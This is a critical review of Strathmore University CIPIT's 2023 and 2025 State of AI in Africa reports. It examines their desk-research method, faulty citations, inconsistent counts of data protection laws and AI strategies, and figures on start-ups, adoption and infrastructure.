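# The State of AI in Africa Report by Strathmore University's CIPIT

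## What the report is and how it was researched

The *State of AI in Africa Report* covers where people and governments in Africa use artificial intelligence (AI), what infrastructure, skills and data exist for building it, and which laws and policies apply. The Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology Law (CIPIT), a research centre at Strathmore University's law school in Nairobi, Kenya, published the first edition in May 2023 (the "2023 report") and a second in 2025 (the "2025 edition"). The 2025 edition is explicitly desk research, meaning that it summarises existing publications and involved no new data collection. The 2023 report contains no statement of method but is almost certainly desk research too.

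### The texts, their authors and their funder

CIPIT's *The State of AI in Africa Report 2023* (2023) first appeared without authors' names. Its web page, CIPIT's *State of AI in Africa* (2023), is dated 22 May 2023. A policy brief, CIPIT's *The State of AI in Africa*, followed in September and condensed the report into four problem areas, each with recommendations for governments, companies or universities. CIPIT also issued a revised version of the report, filed on its site under December 2023, with numbered chapters and a page of acknowledgements.

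Those acknowledgements list a team of six at what CIPIT then called its Artificial Intelligence for Development Policy Centre: the research fellow Valerie Kutima, the research assistants Florence Ogonjo, Natasha Karanja, Doreen Abiero and Lilian Olivia Orero, and the intern Josephine Kaaniru. Angeline Wairegi and Melissa Omino, from CIPIT's management, guided the work. Omino then led the team of nine behind CIPIT's *The State of AI in Africa Report* (2025) as principal investigator. Ogonjo, Karanja and Kaaniru also worked on that edition.

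The International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a Canadian public body that funds research in developing countries, funded the 2023 report and the policy brief. The 2025 edition lists a grant number, 110542, with no funder's name beside it. A Creative Commons licence lets anyone copy and adapt the three 2023 documents for non-commercial purposes if they credit CIPIT and share their versions on the same terms.

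According to its acknowledgements, the 2023 report "stemmed from" CIPIT's Conference on the State of Artificial Intelligence in Africa 2023 (COSAA), and collaborators from the conference helped create the text. The chapters mention the conference only once, as the place where someone said that African governments need to carry out their AI policies and answer for the results. The report does not otherwise distinguish the participants' contributions from the work of its six authors.

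CIPIT's December revision corrected spelling and punctuation and smoothed some sentences, but changed no findings or counts. It left in place a mismatch between two chapters on the number of African countries with data protection laws (33 in one, 35 in the other). A few edits make the tone more confident. In the May text, the potential of AI for African healthcare "is held to be" substantial, and AI "is held to" promote resilience in farming. CIPIT removed both qualifiers but kept the same footnotes. It also did not update the contents, so the December text still describes the spring of 2023.

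After a long introduction, both versions have the same four parts:

- The part on data and privacy deals with surveillance, data breaches and consent.
- The part on innovation covers the infrastructure, skills and local data sets that AI developers need and often lack.
- The part on practical uses collects examples from health, agriculture, law and the creative fields.
- The part on responsible AI, CIPIT's term for building and using AI under principles such as fairness, transparency and accountability, goes through national strategies, data protection laws and the work of the African Union and UNESCO.

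Some of these parts fit the subject better than others. Much of the privacy part is general explanation that is not specific to Africa, including a list of other names for a privacy policy and the requirements of a Californian statute. Its two extended African cases are data breaches at Postbank and Experian in South Africa, and neither involved AI in CIPIT's account. Of the eleven entries in the closing list of "key observations and findings", only the first reports an observation, which is that adoption is mainly in finance, healthcare, agriculture and education. The other ten are essentially recommendations. The 2023 report is therefore closer to a policy paper with examples than to the measurement of the state of AI in Africa that its title might suggest.

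### What "survey" means here

In the policy brief, CIPIT attributes its findings to "a survey on the current AI landscape in Africa". The 2023 report, which is supposed to contain the details, has no methods section and describes no questionnaire, sample or interviews. CIPIT probably used "survey" to mean an overview, though a policymaker could easily take it to mean a questionnaire.

The footnotes give a fair idea of how the report was researched. Apart from one date that is probably a misprint, the access dates for web pages run from 11 April to 16 May 2023, so the team consulted much of its online material in the six weeks before publication. It also relied heavily on a few works. The introduction to the May text, which sets out the main challenges for the continent, has 23 footnotes. By my count, 15 refer to chapters of a single book, *Responsible AI in Africa* (2023), and another four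 to a 2022 overview of AI governance in Africa by Tara Davis and others at ALT Advisory. All six notes in the section on data refer to two web articles from 2020.

Because the 2023 report relies on *Responsible AI in Africa*, agreement between the two doesn't independently confirm either. An overview can reasonably rely on a few good secondary works, and this book was recent and on the subject.

The report also has no rule for choosing countries or cases. Its part on practical uses contains eleven specific African examples: five from Kenya, two each from Egypt and Nigeria, and one each from Ghana and South Africa. The reference for three of them is the company's own website. Without a selection rule, a reader can't tell whether Kenya really has this much of the activity or the team, based in Nairobi, knew the Kenyan start-ups best.

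The same difficulty affects "AI Applications", the interactive dashboard CIPIT built to accompany the research. In the 2023 report, CIPIT calls it "a sample" of the many applications available in Africa, but doesn't explain what counts as an AI application, how the team searched, or when it stopped. Such a sample can show that certain tools exist, but not which sector or country has the most, because that depends on where the team looked. CIPIT nevertheless introduces the dashboard by ranking agriculture, health, fintech and education as the most active sectors and putting the number of AI organisations in Africa at more than 2,400, without a footnote for either claim.

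UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, by contrast put questions to governments for its AI needs assessment in Africa, which makes it a survey in the stricter sense. Officials may not know what local companies are doing and may prefer to look well prepared, but readers of such a survey know who answered. The survey evidence in the 2023 report comes from this assessment, which CIPIT cites on the continent's gaps in data, education and skills, and on the effects of poor connectivity and expensive mobile data.

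### The method of the 2025 edition

CIPIT was more open about its method in the 2025 edition than in the 2023 report. A short methodology section describes the approach as mainly qualitative and lists the sources as government publications, national AI strategies, reports by development organisations, academic literature, policy briefs and news coverage. CIPIT also set out to track progress since the 2023 report.

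CIPIT describes its work on secondary sources as a "systematic review", but it doesn't give the search terms, databases or inclusion and exclusion rules that such a review normally declares so that others can repeat it. Its comparison with 2023 is also hard to support. The 2023 report had no fixed set of countries or indicators and mapped AI in Africa in a single paragraph, while the 2025 edition has a whole chapter of mapping, arranged by region. A project that appears only in the 2025 edition may be new, or CIPIT may have looked in more places.

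The new mapping chapter is broader than the 2023 examples and profiles twelve countries: Kenya, Ethiopia, Rwanda, Uganda, Tanzania, Egypt, Morocco, South Africa, Nigeria, Ghana, Senegal and Cameroon. Coverage is uneven. South Africa is the only country from Southern Africa, and Kenya has the longest profile. One of the Kenyan examples, 19 small weather stations and an app for farmers in Busia County, comes from iLabAfrica, also a Strathmore centre.

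### A small check of the references

Both editions depend on other people's publications, so the support for their claims comes mostly from their references. A check of a few references found careless notes in the 2023 report and a more serious problem in the 2025 edition. The sample was small and not random, so it can't be used to estimate an error rate for either edition.

Footnote 4 is empty in the revised 2023 text but not in the May text. The blank note raised the number of every later note by one, so a cross-reference in note 11 that should lead to the ALT Advisory overview now leads to the blank note. Cross-references were unreliable even before the revision. One for a South African High Court ruling on surveillance reads "Media Defence (n 16)", but note 16 is unrelated to Media Defence and no note gives the full reference. Such mistakes usually come from joining separate drafts without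 renumbering the notes.

The long runs of "ibid", the abbreviation for "same source as the note before", cause more trouble. CIPIT writes that legal technology makes up an estimated 3% of the legal market, and that 40% of African legal start-ups offer online legal services, 26% offer practice management, and so on. Both sentences cite "ibid", which traces back to a comment on the American Bar Association's competence rule for US lawyers, no plausible source for figures on African start-ups. Presumably CIPIT had a real source, and a note added later separated it from the "ibid". As printed, the figures have no support, and CIPIT repeated the 3% in the policy brief.

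The other notes are sound, but some rely on second-hand sources. For example, CIPIT attributes a statement about African data ecosystems to the United Nations Economic Commission for Africa but cites a chapter in *Responsible AI in Africa* for it. CIPIT links directly to the Egyptian and Mauritian AI strategies and to UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics.

The 2025 edition has fuller notes, though some lead only to an organisation's front page or general list of publications rather than to the document itself. The larger problem is in notes 26 and 27, which support the chapter's account of Egypt and Morocco.

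CIPIT writes that Egypt has improved its healthcare by deploying electronic health records with built-in AI, including a large biomedical language model, and links this to efficiency and patient outcomes in public hospitals. Note 26 gives a title about the language model, a lead author named Ahmed Mohamed and a date in April 2024, but its link leads to a different work, by Alorbany, Sheta and colleagues (2025). *AI-Driven Electronic Health Records System for Enhancing Patient Data Management* describes a prototype built by six people at the Egypt-Japan University of Science and Technology, who proposed that Egypt's public hospitals adopt it. They compared 150 summaries written by the model with 150 reference histories and tested the software with simulated users. The health system they describe is quite unlike the one in CIPIT's account. Only 314 Egyptian hospitals had electronic records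 of any kind by October 2024, and the paper lists the lack of AI support for doctors among the faults of existing systems.

The Moroccan case is similar. CIPIT writes that Morocco used AI to predict future earthquakes and to respond to the Al Haouz earthquake of September 2023, and that these systems helped with satellite images, relief logistics and the allocation of resources. Again, the title and lead author in the note don't match the linked paper, *Leveraging AI for Natural Disaster Management* (2023), which the organisers and teams of the Morocco Solidarity Hackathon signed collectively. Students and researchers held this hackathon, a short contest for building prototypes, a week after the earthquake. One team fine-tuned a model to recognise North African roofs in satellite images and map the damage. Another trained an earthquake warning model on Italian seismic data. The project closest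 to being used in the emergency was a live map of villagers' needs, based on information from citizens and charities, which one team worked to improve. Most of the applications CIPIT lists therefore existed in some form as volunteers' prototypes, but the paper contains no evidence that the Moroccan state used them to run its relief effort.

Two of the fifty notes in the mapping chapter are faulty. They matter because they are the only sources for the section on Northern Africa, apart from an "ibid" that repeats the Moroccan one. CIPIT opens that section by describing the region's approach to AI as "structured and state-supported", but its evidence is a university prototype and a volunteer hackathon.

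## AI adoption and research capacity: the findings and their evidence

In its 2023 report, CIPIT finds that AI tool development is most active in agriculture, health, fintech (financial technology) and education, but that most African countries have not widely adopted AI. It names eight exceptions: South Africa, Nigeria, Ethiopia, Kenya, Zimbabwe, Togo, Libya and Ghana. The general finding of low adoption with pockets of activity is probably right, but the list of countries and several of the figures are much less reliable.

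### Sectors and countries

CIPIT first presents its sector ranking as a claim about "the development of AI-enabled tools", but in the closing list of findings it describes the same four sectors as the main areas of "AI adoption". Development and adoption are different, since a sector can have many start-ups and few users. The evidence is also thin for fintech and education, which the section on practical uses does not cover. The closing list names an education chatbot, Botter, and two financial apps, Jumo from South Africa and MipangoApp from Tanzania, without explaining how any of them uses AI.

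CIPIT lists eight countries as having wide AI adoption but doesn't define the term, and it seems to include them for quite different reasons. The report cites Libya and Zimbabwe as cases of harmful use, with autonomous weapons in Libya and facial recognition for surveillance in Zimbabwe. The use of such weapons in Libya doesn't show that hospitals, banks or farmers there use AI. The report cites Togo for using AI to distribute social funds and Kenya for machine learning in farming and education. It gives no example for Ethiopia.

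The source may explain the mixture. CIPIT cites ALT Advisory's overview of AI governance for both the list and the two harmful cases, and a worrying deployment is relevant to governance even where AI is otherwise rare. But that doesn't explain why the list omits Tanzania and Uganda, when CIPIT describes facial recognition at Tanzanian airports and in Kampala. Egypt is also missing, although two of CIPIT's eleven practical examples come from there.

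### Four systems and their users

Nuru, one of the report's African examples, is a Kenyan tool that identifies and diagnoses crop diseases and was still in beta testing. CIPIT writes that 28,000 Kenyan cassava farmers have benefited from it, and gives no user numbers for the other African examples. "Benefited" could mean that a farmer opened the app, received a correct diagnosis or saved a crop. In the 2025 edition, CIPIT puts the number of smallholder farmers in the African market at 250 million, so Nuru had reached at most about one in 9,000 of them.

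Apollo Agriculture, also Kenyan, uses AI to decide which farmers should receive loans. The 2025 edition adds that the company combines satellite images with farm size, crop types and information from field officers to estimate whether a farmer without conventional collateral is likely to repay. It also looks for patterns that might indicate fraud. Farmers in Kenya and Zambia can then borrow to buy better seed and other inputs.

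CIPIT adds that the loans raise yields to about 2.5 times the Kenyan average. This is weak evidence that the AI raises yields. Apollo selects farmers it considers creditworthy, who may have had better farms to begin with, and better inputs would raise yields however Apollo chose its borrowers. A test of the loans would compare similar farmers with and without them, and a test of the AI would compare Apollo's lending decisions with those of an ordinary loan officer.

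The two main health examples are diagnostic. Ilara Health brings a small AI-powered diagnostic device to rural communities in Kenya. In Ghana, minoHealth AI Labs uses a convolutional neural network, a model that learns to recognise visual patterns, to read medical images automatically. Its systems look for conditions such as breast cancer and pneumonia in mammograms and chest X-rays. CIPIT calls Ilara's diagnostics "accurate and affordable", but cites Ilara's own website. Neither edition contains error rates or patient numbers for the two companies.

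### Why capacity is low

CIPIT explains low adoption mainly by a lack of infrastructure, data and skills. Put together from several chapters, the argument about infrastructure and data runs as follows:

1. Internet connections are poor and mobile data is expensive, so fewer people use apps regularly and the market for AI services stays small.
2. People and organisations that do little online produce little digital data. Many organisations also lack the equipment and procedures to turn what they have into usable data sets.
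3. Without enough local data, Africans tend to import models that developers elsewhere trained on foreign data.
4. Those models can fit African users badly, because the patterns in the foreign data differ from local ones. CIPIT expects this to add to inequality.

The argument is plausible, but CIPIT doesn't test the links between its steps. The last step most needs an example, and the 2023 report gives no African case in which an imported model failed. The closest evidence is in the 2025 edition, which describes Intron Health, a Nigerian start-up whose speech-to-text software for clinicians is designed for African accents. A company would have little reason to build this if general speech recognition already worked well in Nigerian clinics. This is only indirect evidence, and a comparison of error rates would be better.

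The second step also contains a tension, because CIPIT writes in one place that Africa is "rich in data" that nobody has aggregated, and in another that less digitised places have less data. Both can be true of different kinds of data, but the remedies differ. The cheapest improvement is to organise and share any useful records that ministries and companies already hold, but where none exist, someone has to pay to collect them.

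Kenya's experience suggests that data sharing is hard to sustain. The Kenya Open Data Initiative began in 2011 and was one of the first of its kind in Africa. CIPIT reports that it became inactive because it lacked money, institutional support and a data governance framework. Kenya's ICT Authority has since included reviving the initiative in a plan for 2024–2027.

Some AI services reach people who have no internet connection. PROMPTS, run by Jacaranda Health in Kenya, sends text messages to pregnant women and new mothers and uses language models to help pick out replies that suggest a medical risk. In Rwanda, Digital Umuganda built a COVID-19 chatbot on USSD, the menu system that works on basic phones without internet access. According to CIPIT, the chatbot gave information to millions of people. Poor connectivity limits services like these much less than an app that diagnoses plants from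 photographs, which needs a camera and usually a data connection.

### Universities and skills

CIPIT finds that African universities have too few staff and too little money for AI projects, and that this partly keeps African scholars out of international discussions. It recommends more places for master's and doctoral students, and teaching on responsible AI within technical degrees. The finding on staff and funding has no footnote. The report gives no figures for papers, laboratories, researchers or graduates, so a reader can't tell how large the shortage is, which countries it affects most, or whether it has since eased. Publication databases record where authors work, so CIPIT could have made a rough count of papers by country without collecting new data.

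CIPIT names more institutions in the 2025 edition but still doesn't measure their output. It lists five universities without giving numbers of students or graduates. The University of Nairobi started a master's degree in AI in 2024, and Maseno University, also in Kenya, offers one too. Strathmore University and the United States International University-Africa, both in Nairobi, teach data science, as does the University of Pretoria in South Africa. Four of the five are Kenyan, including Strathmore, which houses CIPIT.

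CIPIT's closest measure of research capacity is an African Union figure that Africa has about 3% of the world's AI talent. CIPIT doesn't explain who counts as talent. It also doesn't say whether Africa's share includes African researchers working abroad, which matters because CIPIT mentions the emigration of skilled people in the same sentence.

### Languages, data centres and investment since 2023

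The most convincing additions in the 2025 edition concern African languages, for which developers have produced data sets and models that others can inspect. Kencorpus contains 4,442 texts, totalling over 5.6 million words, and about 177 hours of recorded speech in Swahili, Dholuo and Luhya. Masakhane, a volunteer network of researchers on African languages, has released more than 400 models and 20 data sets. In South Africa, the company Lelapa AI built InkubaLM, a small language model for languages including Swahili, Yoruba and isiZulu. CIPIT sees such projects as a shift "from consumption to creation".

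They address the second and third steps of the 2023 argument by supplying local data and reducing the need for imported models. But a released model may have few users, and CIPIT gives no figures on how many people or companies use these. It also doesn't compare their performance with that of the large foreign models African users can already access by phone.

The evidence on computing is harder to interpret. CIPIT cites an industry association's count of over 140 data centres in Africa, most of them in Nigeria, South Africa, Egypt and Kenya, and describes them as a foundation for "sovereign AI". The count covers colocation centres, which rent out space for other companies' servers, and cloud providers' very large centres. It doesn't separate centres with the specialised chips needed to train AI from those that mostly host websites and company records, so it is evidence of local storage but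 not of local training capacity.

Two announced projects relate more directly to AI. In March 2025, Cassava Technologies, an African network and data centre company, announced that it would install supercomputers from the US chipmaker Nvidia in South Africa, and later in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. Businesses and researchers would rent time on them. In May 2024, Microsoft and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, announced a $1 billion plan for Kenya, including a data centre running on geothermal power. CIPIT calls the Kenyan project one of the most significant AI-related investments in sub-Saharan Africa. The 2025 edition's sources for the project are news reports from the day of the announcement, so the $1 billion should be counted as a commitment rather than existing capacity.

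The section on investment contains two errors. CIPIT refers to "Nigeria's InstaDeep", but InstaDeep, which the German company BioNTech bought in 2023 for $680 million, is Tunisian. The mistake credits Nigeria with a very large AI deal that should be credited to Tunisia, which is not among the twelve countries that CIPIT profiles. CIPIT also writes that African technology companies were raising over $2 billion a year "by 2025", but the article in the footnote dates from May 2022, so it can't support a claim about growth after the first edition.

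### Three figures and where they come from

Three of the most quotable numbers in the two editions have different meanings there than in their sources. The clearest case is the 3% for legal technology. CIPIT gives it in the 2023 report as legal technology's share of the legal market, but in the 2025 edition as AI's share of legal technology, and concludes there that AI has a lot of room to grow in the field.

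The 3% figure comes from the *State of Legal Tech in Africa Report* (2022) by Lawyers Hub, a Kenyan law and technology organisation. In that report, the legal tech industry "was estimated to occupy 3% of the legal market share" in July 2022. The 2023 edition's wording is therefore correct and the 2025 edition's is wrong, although only the 2025 edition cites Lawyers Hub. AI's share of African legal technology could be far above or below 3%. The Lawyers Hub report is almost certainly also the uncited source for the 2023 edition's breakdown of legal start-ups, because all five percentages match.

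The original is not very reliable either. Lawyers Hub doesn't explain who estimated the 3% or how. Its text says 40% of start-ups offer online legal services and 26% offer practice management, but a chart on the same page gives 33.9% and 8.93%. The chart probably covers fewer than 60 companies, since Lawyers Hub counts 37 in Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria and says they make up 65% of the total. With so few companies, a single one changes a category's share by nearly two percentage points.

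In the 2023 report, CIPIT writes that only 45% of people in sub-Saharan Africa had mobile phones in 2018. In the 2025 edition, CIPIT gives the same figure as smartphone penetration. The earlier version makes more sense, because CIPIT adds there that many of the phones were too old to run advanced apps, which would be odd if all of them were smartphones. If the earlier version is right, fewer than 45% of people had a smartphone, and the 2025 edition understates the barrier it describes.

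CIPIT cites a 2019 article by Besaw and Filitz for the United Nations University as the source of this figure. A stray "68" appears in the middle of "Sub-Saharan" in the printed sentence, and a stray "60" in the university's name in the footnote. These look like page or note numbers from another document, so CIPIT may have copied the figure and its reference from an intermediate work. The figure dates from 2018, so it was already old in 2023. Newer figures on access are not necessarily more reliable. CIPIT reports that 37% of Africans were online in 2023, while Lawyers Hub puts internet use at 70% in January 2022. Internet use can't have fallen that much in between, so at least one figure is wrong or measures something else.

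The third number, "more than 2,400 AI organisations", has no footnote in CIPIT's 2023 report. It comes from a 2022 report, also called *State of AI in Africa*, by AI Media Group, a South African publishing and events company. The journalist Faustine Ngila summarised that report for the news site Quartz, in an article that *Nairobi Law Monthly* reprinted. According to the summary, over 2,400 companies "list AI as a specialty", 41% of them with fewer than ten employees and another 34% with fewer than 100. AI Media Group's announcement, AI Expo Africa's *New Report Shines a Light on Artificial Intelligence in Africa* (2022), omits the total but puts small and micro businesses at 75% of the sector, which matches the sum of those two shares.

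The phrase about listing AI as a specialty suggests that AI Media Group counted companies by how they describe themselves. If so, a consultancy that offers AI among a dozen other services would qualify. CIPIT called the companies "AI organisations", which sounds like a count of firms that build AI. AI Media Group also runs AI Expo Africa, a trade show, and benefits if the sector looks large. The count may still be right, but that interest is a reason to want to see the method. CIPIT repeated the number in 2025 without a new count, and *AI Startups Mapping in Africa* took it from earlier literature and changed the wording to companies "specializing in AI", so neither adds evidence for it.

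### What later counts add

A stricter definition produces a much smaller number. TechCabal, a technology news site based in Lagos, counts a company as an AI start-up only if it creates value mainly through AI. Using a public data set by the researcher Chinasa T. Okolo, it reviewed 207 such companies across Africa in 2025, compared with 104 in 2022. AI Media Group's total for 2022 was more than twenty times as large. TechCabal's list is incomplete and leaves out InstaDeep as an outlier, but most of the gap is probably due to the stricter definition, not these omissions. The difference in definition may also explain why CIPIT reports over 400 AI-related start-ups in Nigeria alone, nearly twice TechCabal's number for the whole continent.

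The doubling since 2022 fits CIPIT's account of a growing sector, though some of the increase may come from better tracking. A few hundred is a more reasonable starting estimate than 2,400 for the number of African companies whose main business is AI.

The sector ranking is better supported. UNECA, the United Nations Economic Commission for Africa, finds in its own analysis that most AI products on the continent serve financial services, agriculture, healthcare and education, the same four sectors as in the 2023 report. It finds successful use at scale in only some countries, especially Kenya, Nigeria, Egypt and South Africa, with South Africa in the lead. AI Expo Africa names the same four countries as dominant. CIPIT's list of eight includes all of them except Egypt. Libya and Zimbabwe are in neither group.

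These sources support CIPIT on where companies are active and how concentrated that activity is. But they count companies and products, not AI users or papers from African universities, so the claim about weak university research still has no figures to support it.

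## National policies, data protection and the gaps in regulation

In its 2023 report, CIPIT concludes that AI deployment in Africa is "largely unregulated" because the relevant policies are still new. It adds that data protection laws already govern parts of AI, including automated decisions. Both statements were fair in 2023, and African countries still have almost no binding law written specifically for AI. But CIPIT mostly counts laws and strategies, and has much less evidence on what governments do with them.

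### What data protection laws can regulate

The State of AI in Africa Report doesn't explain how a data protection law applies to AI. Under Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019, for example, people generally have the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by a computer if it has legal or similarly significant effects. If a lender's software rejected a farmer's loan application without human involvement, the farmer could ask the lender to reconsider or to have a person decide.

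A data protection law is much less useful against other harms. A crop disease app can give bad advice about a photograph of a leaf without using any personal data. A loan officer who approves whatever the software suggests may also take the decision outside the rule on fully automated decisions, because a human was formally involved.

CIPIT does not mention these limits in the policy brief, where it writes that about 35 African countries "regulate these technologies through data protection laws". The 2023 report makes only the weaker claim that 35 countries have such laws. A country can have a data protection law but no working regulator, or a regulator that has never examined an AI system.

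### Conflicting counts

Counts of laws and strategies vary considerably by source. *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Onunwa and Shehu, 2025) gives its own figures and scores twenty countries. CIPIT published another count of strategies in July 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property in Africa*.

| Source | Date | Countries with data protection laws | Countries with AI strategies |
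|---|---|---|---|
| CIPIT, 2023 report, part on privacy | May 2023 | 33 | no count |
| CIPIT, 2023 report, part on responsible AI | May 2023 | 35 | 3 |
| CIPIT, 2025 edition | 2025 | 40 | 16 |
| Onunwa and Shehu | October 2025 | 35 | over half of 20, including drafts |
| CIPIT, report on intellectual property | July 2026 | no count | at least 13 |

For the count of 33, CIPIT divides 54 countries into 33 with laws (61%), six with drafts, ten with neither and five without data. It cites the legal news service Lexology and UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development agency. The count of 35 has no footnote. The counts may differ because two of the five countries without data had laws, or because two of the drafts had passed. They may also use different definitions. Nigeria, for example, relied on a 2019 regulation, which a strict count of statutes would leave out.

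The rise to 40 by February 2025 is less certain. CIPIT's footnote cites a 2024 UNECA publication, which seems too early to support a February 2025 figure, and links only to UNECA's general publications page. Onunwa and Shehu's more recent figure is lower. Governments rarely repeal data protection laws, so one of the two counts is probably wrong or uses a different definition. Without a list of countries, the increase since 2023 could be anything from zero to seven.

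CIPIT's lists of countries with AI policies differ as well. One passage in the 2023 report lists Mauritius, Egypt, Zambia, Tunisia and Botswana as having "National AI Programs". Another names Egypt, Mauritius and Rwanda as the first with national AI strategies, and says Zambia and Tunisia were still working towards one. CIPIT doesn't define a "program", which could be little more than a task force. Later events support the shorter list: Zambia launched its strategy only in November 2024, and Onunwa and Shehu described Botswana as still drafting its own in October 2025. Rwanda may be missing from the longer list because CIPIT used an older source. The nearest footnote cites a chapter in *Responsible AI in Africa*, and Rwanda adopted its policy in 2022 or 2023 (CIPIT gives both dates).

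The apparent fall from sixteen strategies to thirteen doesn't mean that governments withdrew any. CIPIT used an outside list from July 2025 for its 2026 figure. The list omits Côte d'Ivoire, whose strategy CIPIT analyses in the same report, but includes Lesotho, whose document was a second draft.

### Commitments before 2023

CIPIT calls the Egyptian and Mauritian strategies the most comprehensive in Africa. Egypt's strategy covers AI in government, national development, training and international activities, and promises public dialogue on responsible AI. Mauritius focused on industries including manufacturing, health, biotechnology and shipping, and wanted accountability, ethics and inclusion to guide its regulation. In the policy brief, CIPIT describes Mauritius as "following Egypt", although its footnotes date the Mauritian strategy to 2018 and the Egyptian one to 2021.

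These summaries describe what the governments intended, and CIPIT doesn't report which projects either government paid for or finished. Mauritius proposed a national AI council in 2018 but, according to Onunwa and Shehu, was still setting up an AI unit in a ministry in 2025.

CIPIT also discusses at length Resolution 473 of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the African Union's human rights body. The Commission urged governments to work towards comprehensive legal and ethical rules for AI and robotics, and urged the African Union to develop a regional framework. It also promised to study AI and human rights and to use the study to develop guidelines that reflect African norms and values. The resolution isn't binding in the way a treaty or statute is, and CIPIT doesn't say how far the study had progressed.

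The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (2021) is also non-binding. It sets out ten principles, including privacy, human oversight and transparency, and leaves the 193 member states that adopted it to apply them nationally. CIPIT counts 46 African states among them without citing a source, although all 54 African members of the United Nations belong to UNESCO. CIPIT probably used a list of UNESCO's Africa region alone, since UNESCO places most of North Africa in its Arab region. CIPIT adds in the policy brief that many of these countries had yet to adapt the recommendation to local conditions.

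The African Union had barely started working on AI policy by then. Its communications ministers set up a working group on AI in 2019, and in 2022 its Executive Council asked for work on a continental strategy.

### Surveillance and data breaches

CIPIT's most serious examples of weak regulation concern government surveillance. In 2018, Uganda's president commissioned a camera centre with AI-based facial recognition for the Kampala area. That year, Tanzania also installed AI-based facial recognition for border checks at the Kilimanjaro and Julius Nyerere airports.

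Nigeria's 2018 budget included 2.2 billion naira for a "Social Media Mining Suite", and the government ordered the military to watch for anti-government content online. The budget line is evidence that officials wanted such a tool, but not that they bought it or that it used AI.

Uganda passed a data protection law in 2019, a year after the president commissioned the Kampala centre, so it is a good test of whether such laws can fill the gap. The 2025 edition reports that digital rights groups were worried about security forces in Uganda and Zimbabwe using facial recognition, often without judicial oversight. Uganda's law had apparently not resolved these concerns. But CIPIT's source is a 2022 report by CIPESA, an African internet policy organisation, which it had already used in 2023, so the 2025 edition has no newer evidence on this point.

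In South Africa, the amaBhungane Centre for Investigative Journalism took the government to the High Court, which found that confidential communications between journalists and their sources needed special protection from surveillance. The Constitutional Court upheld the ruling in 2021, which CIPIT doesn't mention. CIPIT introduces the case as an example of concerns about AI surveillance, but it was about the interception of communications. The case is still relevant because the same right to privacy would apply if the state used AI to search intercepted messages.

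The two data breaches in the 2023 report were ordinary security failures. At Postbank, South Africa's post office bank, insiders copied a master key in 2018. Thieves took $3.2 million from customers' accounts, and the bank had to replace about 12 million cards at a cost of $58 million. In 2020, a fraudster posing as a client obtained data on 24 million people and nearly 800,000 businesses from Experian South Africa, a credit reporting company.

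Both cases show how much damage can follow when one organisation holds data on millions of people, and AI developers have reasons to collect data on that scale. Neither case shows that AI makes breaches more likely. CIPIT discusses privacy policies and consent as ways to reduce breaches, but a customer's consent wouldn't have stopped an insider from copying a key, or Experian from trusting an impostor. Tighter access controls and identity checks might have prevented these breaches.

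### The 2023 recommendations and "African AI"

Most of the recommendations in the 2023 report are too general to act on. CIPIT asks for more comprehensive AI policies, clear limits on surveillance, better skills and infrastructure, and good conditions for start-ups, but doesn't say which ministries should act, by when or at what cost. The recommendations in the policy brief are more useful. CIPIT asks that surveillance be legal, necessary and proportionate, which a court can check, and that governments enforce their existing data protection laws.

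CIPIT also wants developers to build "African AI" suited to the continent's needs, and wants Africa to stop "copying and pasting techniques from the Global North". "African AI" could mean AI that Africans build, AI trained on African data, or AI that works well for African users. A foreign company might train an excellent speech model on Yoruba recordings, which could meet the last two definitions but not the first. The definition would matter a lot if governments began to favour African AI in their purchasing. In Kigali in April 2025, signatories of the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence committed to an "African-first" approach to procurement.

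CIPIT doesn't follow its own advice about copying very closely:

- It takes its definitions of consent and of a personal data breach from the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law.
- It uses a Californian statute to explain what a privacy policy should contain.
- It adopted its recommendations for a responsible AI ecosystem from a 2020 index by the British consultancy Oxford Insights and IDRC, the report's funder.
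- It calls in the introduction for strategies "similar to those in first-world nations", and names China, the United States and the European Union.

The 2023 report also leaves out the Malabo Convention, the African Union's 2014 treaty on cybersecurity and data protection, which defines consent too.

The best reply is that adapting a foreign rule is different from copying it. Consent should be informed and freely given anywhere, and African companies that handle Europeans' data benefit from compatible rules. The Malabo definition of consent is also close to the European one. These are good reasons to borrow rules, but adapting them means changing something. For example, a written notice on a website is little use to a Dholuo speaker with a basic phone, so a Kenyan regulator might require a spoken notice in the user's language. CIPIT doesn't work out any such changes to the rules it borrows.

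Others have since made similar arguments. In allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026), Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u argue that copying the European model won't work. The telecoms group Vodacom and the law firm Bowmans want a phased approach built around African conditions, as Whitehead reported in *Vodacom and Bowmans Call for African-Shaped, Phased Approach to AI Regulation* (2026). Phasing in the rules would give Vodacom more time to comply. Calls for African regulation can therefore come from people who want better protection or from companies that would prefer lighter rules.

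### The Continental AI Strategy and the 2025 edition

The African Union's Executive Council endorsed the Continental AI Strategy in Accra in July 2024. The strategy runs from 2025 to 2030 and prioritizes agriculture, education and health. Its "local first" principle holds that Africans should control how AI is designed and used on the continent. Other principles include human rights, transparency and inclusion. The first phase covers research, public engagement and finding partners and money. The frameworks for policy and monitoring, which are the parts closest to regulation, come in the last phase.

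The African Union expects member states to adapt its continental AI strategy into national ones, and gave technical help to 22 of the 35 countries that wanted it. CIPIT describes later national strategies, such as Kenya's and Zambia's, as aligned with the continental strategy. This is weak evidence that the continental strategy influenced them, because CIPIT finds the same main themes in national strategies that governments wrote before it.

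The Malabo Convention binds the states that ratify it. According to the 2025 edition, only 16 of the African Union's 55 members had ratified it more than ten years after its adoption. The African Union is revising the treaty to cover risks from generative AI and predictive analytics.

CIPIT is franker about enforcement in 2025 than it was in 2023, and describes a wide gap between the laws that exist and their enforcement. It also finds that global technology companies provide much of the funding for African AI, mainly for infrastructure. Governments influence projects more through policy and by attracting foreign investment than by paying for them. The edition ends with seven recommendations:

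1. Apply the African Union's 2022 Data Policy Framework through harmonised national laws.
2. Pay for local, open data sets.
3. Make AI part of general development planning.
4. Build regional data centres that run on renewable energy.
5. Put ethical and human rights standards for AI into practice.
6. Expand AI education, especially for underrepresented groups.
7. Extend affordable, fast internet access.

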